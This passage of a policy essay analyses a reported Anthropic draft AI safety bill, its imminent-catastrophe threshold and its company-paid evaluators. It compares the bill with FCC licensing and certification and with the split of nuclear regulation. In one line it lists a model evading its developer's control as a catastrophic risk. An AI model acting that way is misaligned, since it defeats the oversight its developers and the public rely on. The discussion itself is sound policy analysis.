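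Everett and Gold (2026) reported at the end of September that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. Hundt had predicted in July that the next Congress, not this one, would probably pass an AI law.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C. would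 make the decision.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The most important word is "imminent." If evaluators found that a model would let a biology student make a dangerous virus, but nobody knew of a student who was trying, many deaths would be foreseeable. A judge might still reasonably ask for signs of a plot before calling them imminent, and by then the student may already have the instructions.

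In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. A statute that names one narrow ground for blocking a model may lead judges to conclude that Congress ruled out the others. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. After the criticism, the company called the part that overrides state laws imprecise and agreed to change it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

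Anthropic sells the models that the bill would regulate, so it gains from a high threshold. There is still a good argument for involving a judge, because a president who can dismiss any official can also tell that official to block the models of a company he dislikes, and a court is now the main protection against that. But a court can protect companies without such a demanding test. Congress could let the government stop a release immediately for perhaps two weeks, and require it to show a judge that the release poses a substantial risk before extending the order.

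### Licences and equipment approval

The FCC requires approval in advance through licences for exclusive use of a frequency and equipment certification for products such as phones and Wi-Fi routers. For certification, an accredited laboratory measures the device and a private certifier recognised by the FCC approves it.

| System | Before anyone decides | What someone must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
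| FCC spectrum licence | Nobody may use the frequency | The applicant qualifies and, usually, wins an auction | The FCC |
| FCC equipment certification | Nobody may sell the device | The maker's device meets published limits | A private certifier that the FCC recognises |
| Senate draft, as reported | The developer may release the model | The government judges the model unsafe, by a standard still under discussion | The government, subject to challenge in court |
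| Anthropic's draft | The developer may release the model | The government proves a foreseeable, imminent catastrophe from a listed cause | A federal judge |

Both FCC systems require the applicant to show something before it can go ahead, whereas both AI drafts let the developer go ahead unless the government acts, much like the 1983 law that Thierer admires. Allowing products by default suits telephones, because a bad handset does little harm before someone recalls it. With a model that could help to start an epidemic, the same default makes the public bear the consequences of delay and uncertainty.

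The outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft would be paid by the companies they evaluate, as the FCC's testing laboratories are. This does limited harm at the FCC because its limits are numerical and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. A phone, for example, may not deposit more than 1.6 watts of radio energy per kilogram of the user's body tissue, averaged over one gram. Even so, the FCC requires its laboratories to be accredited, and in 2025 it barred those that foreign adversaries control. Anthropic's evaluators would only have to register, although they would be judging something much harder to measure.

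### Can a price-and-access regulator judge danger?

The FCC has seldom had to decide for itself whether something is dangerous, and mostly enforces conclusions that others have reached. It adopted its limits on exposure to radio waves in 1996, based largely on the work of outside scientific bodies. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC had failed to explain why those limits still protected people from harms other than cancer. The FCC also refuses to approve new equipment from Huawei and some other Chinese companies on security grounds, but by law it must rely on Congress or security agencies to determine that a company's equipment is dangerous.

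The FCC's expertise is in scarcity and competition, which fits much of what Hundt wants. Auctioning data centre sites, subsidising schools and watching for companies that shut out rivals are the kinds of task the FCC has done before, sometimes well. Jamison's warning about fixed rules applies more strongly to safety testing, because a test written for this year's models may miss what next year's can do. A sensible law would therefore require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe, but let the testing method change.

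Nuclear regulation is a closer precedent for regulating AI's dangers, and it suggests that one body should not do everything on Hundt's list. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics complained that it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hundt mentions the split and concedes that the new agency did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but he does not discuss the conflict that led to the split. His AI commission would likewise help the industry build and sell its products while deciding whether they were too dangerous. Congress could instead give the economic tasks to a commission like the FCC and model testing to a separate technical agency, which could start with the AI safety researchers the Commerce Department already employs.
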